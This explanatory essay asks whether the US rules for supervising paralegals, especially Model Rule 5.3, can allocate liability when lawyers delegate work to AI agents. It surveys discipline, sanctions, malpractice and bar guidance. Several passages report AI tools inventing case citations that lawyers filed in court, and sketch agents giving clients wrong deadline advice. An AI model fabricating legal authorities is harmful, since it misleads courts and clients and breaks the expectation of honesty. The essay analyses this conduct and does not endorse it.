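# Can the rules for supervising paralegals allocate liability for an AI agent's work?

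## Who can be held to account for legal work

Lawyers in the United States delegate much of their work to paralegals, nonlawyers who do substantive legal work such as drafting documents or summarising evidence. Under this arrangement, the supervision model, the lawyer must oversee the work and is responsible for the result. The conduct rule behind the model is Rule 5.3 of the Model Rules, the American Bar Association's template for lawyers' conduct rules. The rule is binding only in states that adopt it, and states often change it when they do.

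Bar regulators now apply the same idea to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little human prompting, using tools such as email or filing systems. If a lawyer gives an agent a task and the work goes wrong, who bears the loss, and who is punished?

In American law, disciplinary authorities, trial judges and the civil courts each decide who was responsible for a piece of legal work. They do so for their own purposes and on different proof, so they can hold different people responsible. A lawyer may receive only a private letter of reproof after a client loses a million-dollar claim, or may lose a career over a mistake that cost the client nothing.

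### From chatbot to AI agent

When a lawyer asks a chatbot a question, it gives one answer, which doesn't affect the client's case until the lawyer uses it. An AI agent can also take that next step. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the examples of revising pleadings (documents setting out each side's claims and defences) over several rounds, preparing discovery responses (answers to the other side's demands for evidence before trial), coordinating document review, and handling client intake (the first contact, in which a firm gathers a potential client's facts).

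During client intake, a chatbot might draft questions for the lawyer to ask a caller. An agent could hold the conversation itself, search the firm's files for a conflict of interest, send an email and close the enquiry without anyone at the firm reading any of it. If it wrongly tells an injured person that there is another year left to sue, the harm may be done before a lawyer sees any of the exchange. The California guidance warns about the two features that make this possible: agents can have standing access to a firm's email, files and calendars, and they can finish a task without human review or approval. A mistake in one step also affects later steps, since each builds on the one before.

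In *Who supervises the system?*, Meyers and Adler (2026) argue that what a lawyer supervises has changed from a single answer to a whole system of delegated decisions. One is chief executive of Akerman, a large law firm, and the other runs its AI governance.

### Discipline, sanctions and civil claims

Professional discipline means the penalties a state can impose on a lawyer's licence under its conduct rules, from reprimand to disbarment. Anyone may complain, but an official called disciplinary counsel prosecutes the case. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 18* (2020), part of a model procedure for the states, counsel must prove misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a standard higher than the ordinary civil one (more likely than not) and lower than the criminal one. The commentary to the rule describes discipline as a licensing proceeding. This helps explain why charges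 have no time limit, since old conduct always bears on fitness to practise, and why a case does not end just because the lawyer repays the client or settles with the complainant.

Nor does counsel have to prove that the client lost anything. Under the American Bar Association's standards for choosing a penalty, which the Michigan Supreme Court has adopted, potential injury counts as well as actual injury, and so does the lawyer's state of mind. For false documents in court the scale runs roughly as follows:

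- disbarment, where the lawyer meant to deceive the court and did serious harm;
- suspension, where the lawyer knew of the falsehood and let it stand;
- reprimand, where the lawyer was negligent and the falsehood did harm;
- private admonition, for an isolated lapse that did little or no harm.

A lawyer who failed to check an AI agent's work will usually look negligent rather than dishonest, which points towards a reprimand even where the client's loss is large. Disciplinary authorities can order restitution, but the system's stated purpose is to protect the public and the administration of justice, so a client who wants compensation normally has to seek it elsewhere.

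A court sanction is a penalty a judge imposes for misconduct in a case, such as a fine or removal from the case. The opposing side can ask for one, or the judge can raise the matter unprompted. The best-known sanctions rule in federal court is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its claims have a basis in law and fact. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Business Guides* (1991) that signing "denotes merit". Judges also have specific powers to punish abuses in gathering evidence, and an inherent power to punish misconduct that no written rule covers.

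Responsibility under Rule 11 depends on the signature, so it makes little difference whether a paralegal, a junior colleague or an AI agent wrote the text. The rule can also apply to people other than the lawyer. In *Business Guides*, a client who had a lawyer also signed court papers, and the Court held that the rule applied to the client's signature. An earlier decision had confined Rule 11 sanctions to the individual signer, but a 1993 amendment made the signer's law firm jointly responsible in all but exceptional cases.

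The money from a sanction goes to the court or the other side, not to the sanctioned lawyer's client. In the dispute covered by Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a federal judge in Massachusetts found that a California lawyer had relied on fictitious and inaccurate citations in three filings. The judge barred the lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered a payment of up to $10,000 towards the opposing side's legal costs.

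Clients who want to recover their own losses must sue. Legal malpractice is a client's civil claim that a lawyer's carelessness or breach of duty caused a loss. According to an American Bar Association article on defences to such claims, the client must prove that the lawyer owed them a duty, that the lawyer breached it, and that the breach proximately caused actual damages, meaning that the link was close enough for the law to count it.

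Much of the difficulty in suing a lawyer for negligence is proving causation. In an appeal summarised in the Professional Negligence Law Reporter, the court held that a client must show that, but for the lawyer's negligence, the client would have won the original suit or avoided the damage. The client lost because speculation was not enough. In effect, the client has to try the original case again within the new one. The lawyer may also have defences, including time limits and the client's own negligence. Johnson and Loomis (2012) point out in *Malpractice Liability Related to Foreign Outsourcing of Legal Services* that a client who seeks the return of the lawyer's fees need show only a clear and serious breach of duty, not damage, though this remedy returns at most what the client paid the lawyer.

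Third parties have fewer grounds to sue a lawyer than clients do. A lawyer ordinarily owes the duty of care to the client, not to the client's opponent, so an opponent who wants damages usually must sue for some other wrong, such as fraud.

A breach of the conduct rules does not settle the civil claim. The rules, in the text that Kansas Courts publish, provide that a violation should not by itself give a client a cause of action or create a presumption that the lawyer breached a legal duty.

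Suppose an AI agent puts an invented precedent into a brief, the judge notices, and the client wins anyway. The lawyer may face a sanction and a disciplinary complaint, but the client has no loss to sue over. Now suppose the agent miscalculates a deadline and the client permanently loses a strong claim. The malpractice damages could be very large, but Rule 11 would not apply because nobody signed a false or baseless paper, and discipline for one missed deadline may be mild.

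On 24 November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, over several client matters. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), one was a federal lawsuit in which Wilson had used AI to draft a brief that cited four nonexistent cases. When told to produce them, she filed 1,395 pages of other case law, and she did not admit that she could not find the four until the judge questioned her at a hearing. The judge fined her $7,500 and declined to hold her client in contempt. A separate matter, a dispute over a roofing contract with no reported connection to AI, ended in a $625,000 malpractice judgment for the couple she had represented. Wilson had paid none of the court-ordered penalties by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026, and she owed more than $647,000 when she was suspended. Even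 when a court finds a lawyer liable, the injured client can recover only what the lawyer or her insurer is able to pay.

When the State Bar of California writes that a lawyer "remains fully responsible" for work done with AI, it is describing the lawyer's professional duties. Johnson and Loomis observe that bar ethics opinions are advisory, concern disciplinary consequences, and normally leave open whether the same conduct would support a civil claim. The California guidance is a similar kind of document, so a lawyer can be fully responsible in its sense without owing the client compensation.

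### Direct and vicarious liability

Civil law can hold the person in charge liable for a helper's mistake in two ways. Under direct liability, people are liable for their own fault, including carelessness in choosing or supervising a helper. Under vicarious liability, they are liable for another person's wrong because of their relationship to that person, even if they were not at fault themselves. A bakery that gives its van to a driver it knows to be reckless is directly liable for a crash the driver causes through recklessness. If the bakery chose and trained its driver well, it is still vicariously liable when the driver causes a crash by running a red light while delivering bread.

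Vicarious liability arises mostly in employment. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars that restates the common law, gives the general rule that employers are liable for torts (civil wrongs) that employees commit within the scope of their work. This includes law offices, and a 1979 bar journal column, *Legal Malpractice Forum*, already treated it as settled that a lawyer may be liable for the negligence of partners, associates, legal assistants and clerical staff who act within the authority the lawyer gave them, but not of those who exceed it.

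The justification is partly about incentives and partly about who should bear the loss. Johnson and Loomis consider the hard case of a partner whose theft of client funds nobody could have foreseen. The firm may still have to pay, because it ran the business and took the profits. If it must count such losses as a cost of its methods, it will judge more accurately whether those methods are worth using. The same reasoning clearly has force for a firm that saves money by replacing staff with software.

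Johnson and Loomis find nothing comparable to vicarious liability in lawyer discipline, where supervisors answer only for what they themselves did, knew or neglected. A lawyer who properly trained a paralegal and checked their work may therefore owe the client damages for the paralegal's mistake but face no disciplinary charge.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply both ideas to AI agents built on large language models, the text-trained systems behind modern chatbots. Carelessly choosing an agent for a task becomes negligent selection, and failing to monitor it becomes negligent supervision. This part of the transfer is fairly easy because the fault is always human. For vicarious liability, they have to assume that the user exercises enough control over the agent, since someone who hires an independent contractor is not usually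 vicariously liable. A more basic problem is that vicarious liability passes on a wrong that somebody else committed, and it is doubtful that software can commit one.

### Who is left to pay

An AI agent cannot itself be held to account for legal work, because only a legal person can owe a debt or hold a licence. A legal person is a human being or an organisation, such as a company, to which the law gives rights and duties of its own. A court can enter judgment against a company and seize its bank account, but an AI agent cannot be a defendant and has no account to seize. Liability insurance pays what the insured person legally owes, so an agent that cannot owe anything has no liability to insure. Professional discipline requires a licence, which, as Meyers and Adler note, an agentic system does not have.

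The word "agent" is confusing here because it had a legal meaning long before software engineers used it. *Client Liability for an Attorney's Torts* (2020), drawing on the standard restatement of the subject, describes agency as a relationship between two persons. Both agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. Software cannot consent in that sense. Gabison and Xian find the agency framework useful for analysis, but accept that today's AI agents fall short of a true agency relationship for this reason.

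That leaves the people and companies around the agent, starting with the lawyer who delegated the task and the law firm. A paralegal who operated the agent may be at fault too, though paralegals can seldom pay a large judgment. The next candidates are the vendor that supplies the AI product to the lawyer and, often, a separate model developer, since Gabison and Xian find that companies selling agents largely get the underlying models from others. An insurer may end up paying for any of them. Snape (2026) reported in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* that underwriters of lawyers' malpractice insurance, known as errors-and-omissions (E&O) cover, were seeing losses rise as the profession took up AI.

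The client bears any loss that the others do not. That includes losses the client cannot prove, losses too small to justify a lawsuit, and judgments that a lawyer without money or insurance never pays. A client can even be sued over the lawyer's conduct, because the client is the lawyer's principal, and principals are generally liable for their agents' torts.

Many bar regulators hold that lawyers' existing duties cover AI agents, and that a lawyer should therefore answer for an agent's work much as for a paralegal's. Critics reply that supervision rules fail when the assistant owes no duties of its own, or that AI companies should bear part of the liability.

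## What US law asks of the lawyer and the paralegal

Both sides of that argument assume that a lawyer is responsible for a paralegal's work. This is only partly true in professional discipline, because Rule 5.3 treats a paralegal's misconduct as the lawyer's own violation in only a few situations. The assumption is more accurate in civil law, where a firm can owe damages for a paralegal's mistake even if no lawyer at the firm knew about it.

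### Rule 5.3, paragraph by paragraph

The rule applies to any nonlawyer employed by, retained by, or associated with a lawyer. Its three paragraphs impose different duties on different lawyers.

Paragraph (a) of Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* requires partners and other lawyers with comparable authority to make "reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has in effect measures" that give reasonable assurance that nonlawyers' conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own professional obligations. The official comments, which appear with Maine's version in *Me. R. Prof. Cond. 5.3*, describe these measures as internal policies and procedures. A shared calendar of court deadlines would be one example. According to the notes in *Ohio R. Prof'l. Cond. 5.3*, the Supreme Court of Ohio cited the Model Rule in a 1993 case, *Disciplinary Counsel v. Ball*, as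 establishing a duty to maintain office procedures that ensure staff complete delegated work properly.

A managing partner, or a manager who is not a partner, can therefore breach paragraph (a) without ever having met the paralegal. The notes in *Vt. R. Prof. Cond. 5.3* record a revision that made this explicit for lawyers who manage corporate and government legal departments.

Paragraph (b) requires the lawyer with direct authority over the nonlawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the nonlawyer's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's obligations. Under the comments, supervisors should take into account that nonlawyers have no legal training and face no professional discipline.

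The rule doesn't list the steps a supervisor should take, but the American Bar Association's *ABA Model Guidelines for the Utilization of Paralegal Services* (2018) do. The lawyer should make sure that the paralegal has the education and experience for the task, give adequate instructions, monitor progress and review the finished work. The commentary cites *Spencer v. Steinman* (1998), in which a federal court in Pennsylvania sanctioned a lawyer under Rule 11 after a paralegal failed to serve a subpoena for documents on the parties to a lawsuit. The lawyer had not made sure that the paralegal was adequately trained or properly supervised her once she had the task.

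Only paragraph (c) makes the lawyer responsible for what the nonlawyer did. It covers conduct that would break the rules if a lawyer did it, and it applies in two situations, which the American Bar Association's *Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* (2022) sets out:

- the lawyer orders the conduct, or ratifies it while knowing specifically what it was;
- the lawyer is a manager or direct supervisor, learns of the conduct while there is still time to avoid or reduce the harm, and fails to take reasonable action.

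Suppose a paralegal backdates a witness's signature on a sworn statement. The first condition applies if the lawyer asked for this, or if the lawyer finds out afterwards, approves and uses the document. The second condition applies if the supervising lawyer learns of it two days before a hearing and does nothing. But if no lawyer finds out, paragraph (c) does not apply, however serious the paralegal's conduct was. Disciplinary counsel would instead have to prove that the firm's procedures or the lawyer's supervision fell short.

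Discipline under Rule 5.3 therefore depends on fault, unlike strict liability. Paragraphs (a) and (b) require effort rather than success, so a lawyer who doesn't supervise at all may be in breach before anything goes wrong.

Summaries for lawyers often leave out the conditions in paragraph (c), which makes the rule sound much harsher than it is. For example, an ABA Journal article on working with paralegals describes the rule as making a supervising lawyer responsible for ethical violations that nonlawyers commit.

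A lawyer can also violate a different rule by letting a nonlawyer do a lawyer's job. The Supreme Court of Nevada approved a public reprimand for Glen Lerner, a personal injury lawyer, over the work of Kevin Rowe, a former paralegal in his Las Vegas office who had become a lawyer in Arizona but not in Nevada. The court found that Lerner himself had assisted in the unauthorised practice of law, meaning legal practice without the necessary licence, because Rowe's conduct followed the firm's own policies and practices.

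### The paralegal guidelines and the 2012 revision

Guideline 1 of the American Bar Association (ABA)'s paralegal guidelines is much broader than Rule 5.3(c). It makes a lawyer "responsible for all of the professional actions of a paralegal" who works at the lawyer's direction, regardless of what the lawyer ordered or knew. The ABA tells lawyers to look first to Rule 5.3 and does not intend the guidelines to be inconsistent with it, as Guideline 1 would be if it were read as a rule of discipline.

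The commentary bases the lawyer's responsibility on agency law as well as the conduct rules. This suggests that "responsible" is better read as covering both the professional duty to supervise and the possible duty to pay for the paralegal's mistakes.

The guidelines let a lawyer delegate most tasks that no other law or rule reserves to lawyers, as long as the lawyer stays responsible for the work. Under Guideline 3, the lawyer may not delegate responsibility for establishing the attorney-client relationship, setting the fee or giving the client a legal opinion. The guidelines do not bind anyone unless a state adopts them. In 2021, Illinois State University reported that 12 states and seven state bar associations had adopted versions of them.

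In 2012, the American Bar Association changed "Nonlawyer Assistants" in the title of Rule 5.3 to "Nonlawyer Assistance" because of outsourcing. It had already issued a formal opinion on outsourcing in 2008. The Illinois State Bar Association's *ISBA Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* recounts that the 2008 opinion allowed a lawyer to send work to outside lawyers and nonlawyers if the lawyer remained ultimately responsible for it, as though the outsiders belonged to the firm.

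The 2012 revision put similar guidance into the comments to the rules. The ABA Journal's *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing* reported that a new comment to Rule 5.3 allowed lawyers to hire nonlawyers outside the firm if they made reasonable efforts to keep the arrangement compatible with their ethical duties. The commission behind the change said it was neither endorsing nor rejecting outsourcing. The new comments covered outside help in general, not just work sent overseas, which is what most lawyers took "outsourcing" to mean, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2013). The Vermont notes, for example, mention vendors that store information about a client's case.

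In the revision, the association changed the rule's title and comments but left the duties in its three paragraphs as they were. Those paragraphs still refer to "a nonlawyer" and "the person's conduct", wording that fits a paralegal or a contractor more easily than software. Some states did not change the title. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Rule 4-5.3* (1993) still had "Assistants" in its heading after a revision in 2017.

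The association's paralegal committee believed the change did not affect how Rule 5.3 applied to paralegals. The change has mattered more for technology, and the association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the rule to generative AI.

### What the firm owes the client

A client who sues for damages does not have to meet the conditions in paragraph (c), because vicarious liability does not depend on what any lawyer knew.

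The Nevada Supreme Court's *Busch v. Flangas* (1992) shows how little contact a lawyer needs to have had with a client to face liability. To sell her pastry shop, Mary Busch made an appointment at Peter Flangas's law office with Delwin Potter, a law clerk she believed to be a lawyer. The sale documents were ready, but Potter did not file the statement that would have protected her claim on the bakery equipment until the buyers finished paying. The buyers went bankrupt and Busch lost the equipment.

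Flangas argued that he could not be liable because he had never met Busch or tried to provide legal services to her. The court disagreed, saying that Flangas could have to answer for Potter's carelessness if it occurred in the course of Potter's work for him. It reversed a ruling that had ended the case early and sent the dispute to trial, without finding either man liable. One open question was whether Potter had been working under Flangas or under another lawyer who sometimes used his services.

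The firm also has its own duty to the client, and it keeps that duty when it delegates the work. Under the North Carolina State Bar's *Guidelines on the Use of Paralegals*, a lawyer can never delegate professional responsibility for the services a client receives. In the civil case *Tegman v. Accident & Medical Investigations, Inc* (2001), the Court of Appeals of Washington treated poor work by a supervised paralegal as the supervising lawyer's negligence, not the paralegal's.

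A client of an ordinary firm can usually recover the same money by either of these routes, but they require different proof. A claim based on the firm's own duty depends on what the firm undertook to do and whether it took proper care, rather than on a wrong by the helper. This claim matters more when the helper is an independent contractor or something that cannot commit a legal wrong.

### How far supervision protects the paralegal

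When a lawyer is responsible for a paralegal's work, the paralegal usually does not face professional discipline for it. Most paralegals have no licence to lose, and the American Association for Justice notes that they generally do not have to take an ethics exam and that state bars cannot make them attend regular ethics courses.

*What's in a Name?*, an article in the Connecticut Bar Journal, found that the states that had considered civil malpractice claims against nonlawyers were split. Some courts had ruled that a paralegal could not commit legal malpractice because a paralegal is not an attorney. Others asked whether the person had provided legal services, whatever their job title. There had been few claims against paralegals, but the article predicted more and argued that courts were likely to allow them.

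The easiest cases involve people who pretended to be lawyers. In *Pytka v. Hannah*, which the article describes, a law firm listed Douglas Feinberg as "of counsel", a title for a lawyer with continuing ties to a firm, though he had no licence in any state. His tax advice on the sale of a company cost a client more than $300,000, and the court held him liable for malpractice. Such cases give little guidance on an honest paralegal whose supervisor knows what the paralegal is doing.

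*Tegman* is more useful because it concerned a real paralegal who lost her supervisor. Richard McClellan, who had never been a lawyer, ran a business in Washington state that handled injured people's claims. In July 1991 he hired Deloris Mullen as a paralegal. The lawyer she regarded as her supervisor resigned in early September. McClellan told her that another lawyer, James Bailey, would take over. Mullen did not confirm this with Bailey, who eventually told her he was not supervising her.

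Mullen continued to negotiate settlements in the meantime, and rejected one offer without the client's knowledge. She knew of serious improprieties in the business but did not warn the clients when she left in December. McClellan then settled three of their cases without permission, forged their names on the cheques and put the money in his own account.

The Court of Appeals of Washington held that a paralegal who performs legal services knowing that no supervising attorney is responsible for the case must meet an attorney's standard of care. It rejected Mullen's argument that a paralegal, by definition, works under a lawyer, so the lawyer must be the one practising law and owing a duty to clients. A competent attorney would have warned the clients, and the court accepted that they would probably then have withdrawn their cases in time.

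The trial judge had put Mullen's share of the fault at 10% in each case, but Mullen was jointly and severally liable with the others, so each client could seek the full compensatory damages from her. These damages totaled about $67,000 across the three clients.

In *Tegman v. Accident & Medical Investigations* (2003), the Supreme Court of Washington reversed part of this decision by five votes to four, but the reversal did not concern the standard of care for paralegals. Lorinda Noble, a lawyer who had worked for McClellan before Mullen arrived, had challenged the calculation of damages. The majority held that, under a Washington statute, careless defendants share liability only for harm caused by carelessness, not by somebody else's deliberate wrongs. The court had declined to review Mullen's case, so the judgment against her stood. A paralegal who later made the same mistake could benefit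 from this limit on liability, but would still have to meet an attorney's standard of care.

The Court of Appeals also said that if Mullen had had a responsible supervisor, any deficiency in her work or in the supervision would have counted as the lawyer's negligence, even if the two had rarely been in contact. On that view, even a badly supervised paralegal has considerable protection, so long as a lawyer really is responsible for the case.

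This is the strongest support in these cases for the idea that supervision protects the paralegal, but the court did not need to decide the point because Mullen had no supervisor. *What's in a Name?* takes the opposite view, that a client could sue a negligent paralegal even where supervision was adequate. *Busch* gives some support to that view. Potter and Flangas both claimed that another lawyer had supervised Potter's work, but the court still let the claim against Potter go forward, without explaining what difference good supervision would have made.

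In *Jones v. Allstate Insurance* (2002), the Supreme Court of Washington also looked at the work rather than the job title. A driver covered by Allstate had badly injured Janet Jones, whose hospital stay cost nearly $75,000. An Allstate claims adjuster helped her family with their paperwork for two months, then sent a $25,000 cheque and asked Jones to sign a document giving up all her claims. The adjuster did not properly explain the legal consequences or suggest independent legal advice. The court held that adjusters who prepare such documents and advise people to sign them must meet an attorney's standard of care.

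The adjuster was not a paralegal, and the ruling concerned Allstate's duty rather than her personal liability. *Jones* is therefore good evidence that someone without a law licence can owe a lawyer's standard of care, but weak evidence about a paralegal working under a lawyer.

Paralegals are still liable for deliberate wrongs, such as stealing from a client, whoever was supervising. They can also be prosecuted for unauthorised practice, despite their job title. In *State v. Hunt*, which the Court of Appeals followed in *Tegman*, a self-described paralegal had run a claim settlement company and reached settlements without consulting clients. The appeal court upheld his criminal conviction. In Nevada, according to the Clark County Bar Association's *What Exactly Is The Unauthorized Practice of Law?*, a third offence within seven years is a felony that carries one to four years in prison.

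### The paralegal's own duties

Paralegals owe duties to their employers as well as to the public. Under general agency law, a paralegal is an agent of the firm and owes it loyalty and reasonable care. The paralegal must also follow the firm's lawful instructions and protect its confidential information. An employment contract can add to these duties.

| Source | What it requires of the paralegal | Who can enforce it |
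|---|---|---|
| Agency law and employment | Loyalty, care, obedience to lawful instructions, confidentiality | The employer, through dismissal or a civil claim |
| Tort law | Not to harm others deliberately or, where the state allows the claim, through negligent legal work | The injured person |
| Unauthorised-practice law | Not to practise law without the necessary licence | State authorities, including prosecutors |
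| A state licence, where one exists | Compliance with the licensee's conduct rules | The licensing authority |
| Paralegal associations' codes | Compliance with the association's ethical standards | The association, against people who accept its rules |

The duties in the first four rows are binding. Oregon, an example of the fourth row, licenses some paralegals to provide limited services in family and landlord-tenant cases without a supervising lawyer, and can discipline them. That independent work falls outside the supervision model because no lawyer has delegated it.

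The codes in the last row are voluntary for most paralegals. The two main national bodies are the National Association of Legal Assistants, which first adopted a code in 1975, and the National Federation of Paralegal Associations, which adopted one in 1993. Paralegals with a credential from either must take regular ethics courses. People can usually work as paralegals without joining either body or getting a credential, although states may restrict use of the title. Under The Florida Bar's *Rule 4-5.3*, anyone who offers services to the public as a paralegal must work for or under a lawyer or law firm.

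The American Bar Association addressed its guidelines to lawyers, so they add no duties for paralegals directly. Under Guideline 1, however, lawyers must teach paralegals about the conduct rules and require them to follow those rules. A paralegal who then reveals a client's secret has disobeyed an employer's instruction, and the firm can punish the paralegal for it even though no disciplinary authority can.

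### A missed deadline

Suppose an injured client has until 1 March to sue. A paralegal enters the deadline in the firm's calendar as 1 May. The lawyer relies on the entry and files in April. The court dismisses the case as too late, and the client loses a claim worth $200,000.

The firm probably owes the client that money. *§15.1 Elements of a Legal Malpractice Claim* lists the elements of malpractice in Washington, and two of them, the attorney-client relationship and the breach of duty, should be fairly easy to prove here. The client can argue that the firm is vicariously liable for the paralegal, that the firm breached its own duty, and that the lawyer was careless in trusting the calendar.

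The other two, damage and causation, depend on what "worth $200,000" means. If the client can prove that a timely lawsuit would have brought in $200,000, the loss is $200,000. A 40% chance of winning $500,000 also has an expected value of $200,000, but a client with that claim would normally recover nothing, because the original lawsuit would more likely than not have failed.

The client might also sue the paralegal. In Washington, the remark in *Tegman* about supervised paralegals would give the paralegal a good defence, but a court in another state might allow the claim. Suing the paralegal would rarely gain the client much, since the client can recover the loss only once and the firm usually has more money. The firm's insurance may also cover the paralegal. *What's in a Name?* found that many standard malpractice policies include employees for professional services they provide on the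 firm's behalf.

The paralegal has also breached the duty of care to the firm, which an AI agent making the same mistake could not do. The firm could in principle claim its losses from the paralegal, though dismissal or retraining is more realistic.

Professional discipline depends on facts that hardly matter to the client's claim. If the firm had a sensible calendar system, trained the paralegal and had a second person check important dates, its lawyers may have complied with Rule 5.3 despite the loss. If the paralegal was new and nobody ever checked the entries, the managers may have breached paragraph (a) and the supervisor paragraph (b). Paragraph (c) would matter if the supervisor noticed the wrong date on 20 February, when there was still time to file, and did nothing. The paralegal faces no professional discipline in any of these cases because they have no licence.

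Courts seldom extend the deadline for starting a lawsuit because a law office misread its calendar, but they can be more forgiving about some deadlines later in a case. The best-known example involving a paralegal is *Pincay v. Andrews* (2004), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States.

The losing side in that case had 30 days to file a notice of appeal. A paralegal misread the rule and told the lawyer they had 60 days, the limit when the government is a party. The government was not a party, and the litigation had lasted more than 15 years. The lawyer discovered the error during the next 30 days, when the rules allow a trial judge to extend the deadline for "excusable neglect", and the judge granted the extension.

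A panel of three appeal judges overturned the extension. The majority held that the lawyer should not have delegated the calendar to a paralegal and that relying on one was inexcusable as a matter of law. Eleven judges then reheard the case and restored the extension. They described delegating repetitive tasks to paralegals as a necessary part of modern practice, and thought trained specialists might calculate deadlines more accurately than individual lawyers. The lawyer was still responsible for an error, whoever had made it.

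The Ninth Circuit did not think that this was a small mistake. It called the misreading "egregious" and found both the paralegal and the lawyer negligent. But negligence did not settle whether to excuse the delay. The trial judge had to weigh four things:

- whether the delay would harm the other side;
- how long it was and how it would affect the proceedings;
- the reason for it, including whether the party could have controlled it;
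- whether the party had acted in good faith.

Only the reason counted against the extension. Judge Alex Kozinski, in dissent, thought that this factor should carry the most weight. Judge Marsha Berzon replied in a separate opinion that a judge could excuse an error that no decent lawyer would have made, if the lawyer caught it quickly and it hurt no one.

A client cannot count on such leniency. The majority said it would have found it hard to reverse the trial judge if he had refused the extension. The Ninth Circuit (2017) later upheld a refusal in *Hoy v. Yamhill County*, even though three of the four factors favoured the late party. In that case a lawyer, not a paralegal, had made the mistakes, along with many others during the litigation. Some other federal appeals courts have held that misreading a clear rule can never be excusable. Mooney, in a proposal for reform, criticises the courts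 for applying the standard inconsistently. Many states allow little or no extra time to appeal, whatever the reason.

If a court excuses the error, the client keeps the appeal and may have little to sue the firm for beyond any extra legal costs. But the lawyer was still careless, and disciplinary counsel could ask why nobody had checked the paralegal's date.

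## The view that lawyers' existing duties already cover AI agents

Most American bar regulators hold that a lawyer owes the client competent work and the court honest filings, no matter who or what produced the draft. If an AI agent rather than a paralegal had misread the appeal deadline in *Pincay*, they would still ask the lawyer why nobody had checked the date. In their view, AI agents may make these duties harder to carry out but do not change them. The Alabama State Bar puts this most plainly in *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), its ethics opinion 2026-01, which states that AI "does not create new ethical duties for lawyers".

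Regulators agree on this conclusion much more than on the law behind it. Some compare an AI agent to a paralegal. Others treat it as a service the lawyer buys from a vendor, or as equipment that a competent lawyer must know how to use. The choice can affect which lawyer in a firm is responsible and what disciplinary counsel would have to prove.

### Why the lawyer should answer

A client whose case has gone wrong usually can't tell whether the fault lies in the underlying model, the vendor's software, the instructions a paralegal typed or a document the firm forgot to upload, and can't search the computers that hold the evidence. If clients had to identify who was at fault before they could complain, many would give up. When the lawyer is responsible for all of it, the client only needs to know who their lawyer was. A judge who finds an invented precedent in a brief also needs to know who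 is responsible, because someone must correct the filing quickly, and the lawyer who signed it can do so.

The lawyer also made the decisions that created the risk. The lawyer chose the agent, gave it access to particular files and accounts, and decided which of its actions would need approval. The client may not even know the agent exists. The Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025) bases responsibility partly on the choice of tool. It states that lawyers are responsible for selecting the tools they use in a case, and that the lawyer, not the tool, is ultimately responsible for the work. If handing work to software reduced a lawyer's responsibility, the least careful firms would have the strongest reason to do it.

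Another argument for this view rests on licensing. A state lets lawyers sell legal advice because it can examine them beforehand and discipline them afterwards. An agent that advised clients without a responsible lawyer would be outside that system. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) cites a joint opinion in which the Pennsylvania and Philadelphia bar associations suggested that a lawyer who lets an AI program give legal advice may be helping its programmer to practise law without a licence. On this argument, it is lawful to use the agent only because a lawyer is responsible for it.

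The lawyer's responsibility also does not depend on new legislation. In November 2023, Colorado used its ordinary rules on competence, diligence and candour to discipline a lawyer who had filed a motion with AI-invented citations. General duties also stay applicable for longer than rules about particular products. The Washington State Bar Association avoided narrow definitions because it expected the technology to keep changing. The New York City Bar Association's ethics committee similarly wanted "guardrails" rather than new rules "that could stymie developments", according to the New York Daily Record (2024).

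In August 2026, another committee of the same association went further and called for a national framework on AI within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. It also concluded that AI cannot replace professional legal judgment. The two committees disagree much more about whether to write AI into the rules than about whether lawyers should stay in charge.

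The argument for a single responsible lawyer works best for court filings, where a signature already identifies someone. It is weaker for an intake agent that a firm's managers installed, twenty lawyers share, and callers talk to before any lawyer has taken their case. The responsible lawyer could then be the managing partner, the partner who runs intake, or whoever would have taken the case. Existing duties may cover all three, though not in the same way.

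### From Formal Opinion 512 to the 2026 guidance

The American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI, in July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers may not rely on an AI tool alone to advise a client, negotiate a claim or do anything else that needs a lawyer's personal judgment. They are "fully responsible" for their work for the client, regardless of how much of the tool's output they check.

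How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. The association gave the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. The lawyer can first test the tool by reading a small subset of the contracts and comparing them with their summaries. If those summaries are accurate, the lawyer does not necessarily have to read all the rest.

This matters for AI agents because it allows a lawyer to rely on work that nobody at the firm has read. It also shows that "fully responsible" cannot mean that every error is a disciplinary offence. A lawyer who tested the tool sensibly has probably met the duty of competence even if an unread summary is wrong. The lawyer must still deal with the error and its consequences for the client.

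The association had text-producing tools mainly in mind. By 2026 state bars were writing about software that can also act, and the State Bar of California produced some of the most detailed advice. Its main principle is that the more autonomy a system has, the more oversight the lawyer must provide. For agents, this means that lawyers:

- must review and approve every document before it goes to a court, and must not let an agent file documents or communicate with the court by itself;
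- must not let an agent send client information outside the firm without appropriate safeguards and human review;
- must not let an agent make substantive legal decisions or give legal advice without meaningful supervision and review;
- should reassess the system periodically, because updates can change how it behaves, and when they use it for a new kind of legal task.

California's advice is hard to reconcile with the American Bar Association's allowance for sampling. The State Bar of California makes lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". Suppose an agent sorts 50,000 emails into relevant and irrelevant. Each label is an output, so on a literal reading the lawyer would have to check all of them, and the agent would save little time. Elsewhere in its advice, the State Bar asks for "verification mechanisms" and oversight that keeps professional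 judgment with the lawyer. A well-designed sample could meet that standard, so it is unclear whether sampling is enough in California.

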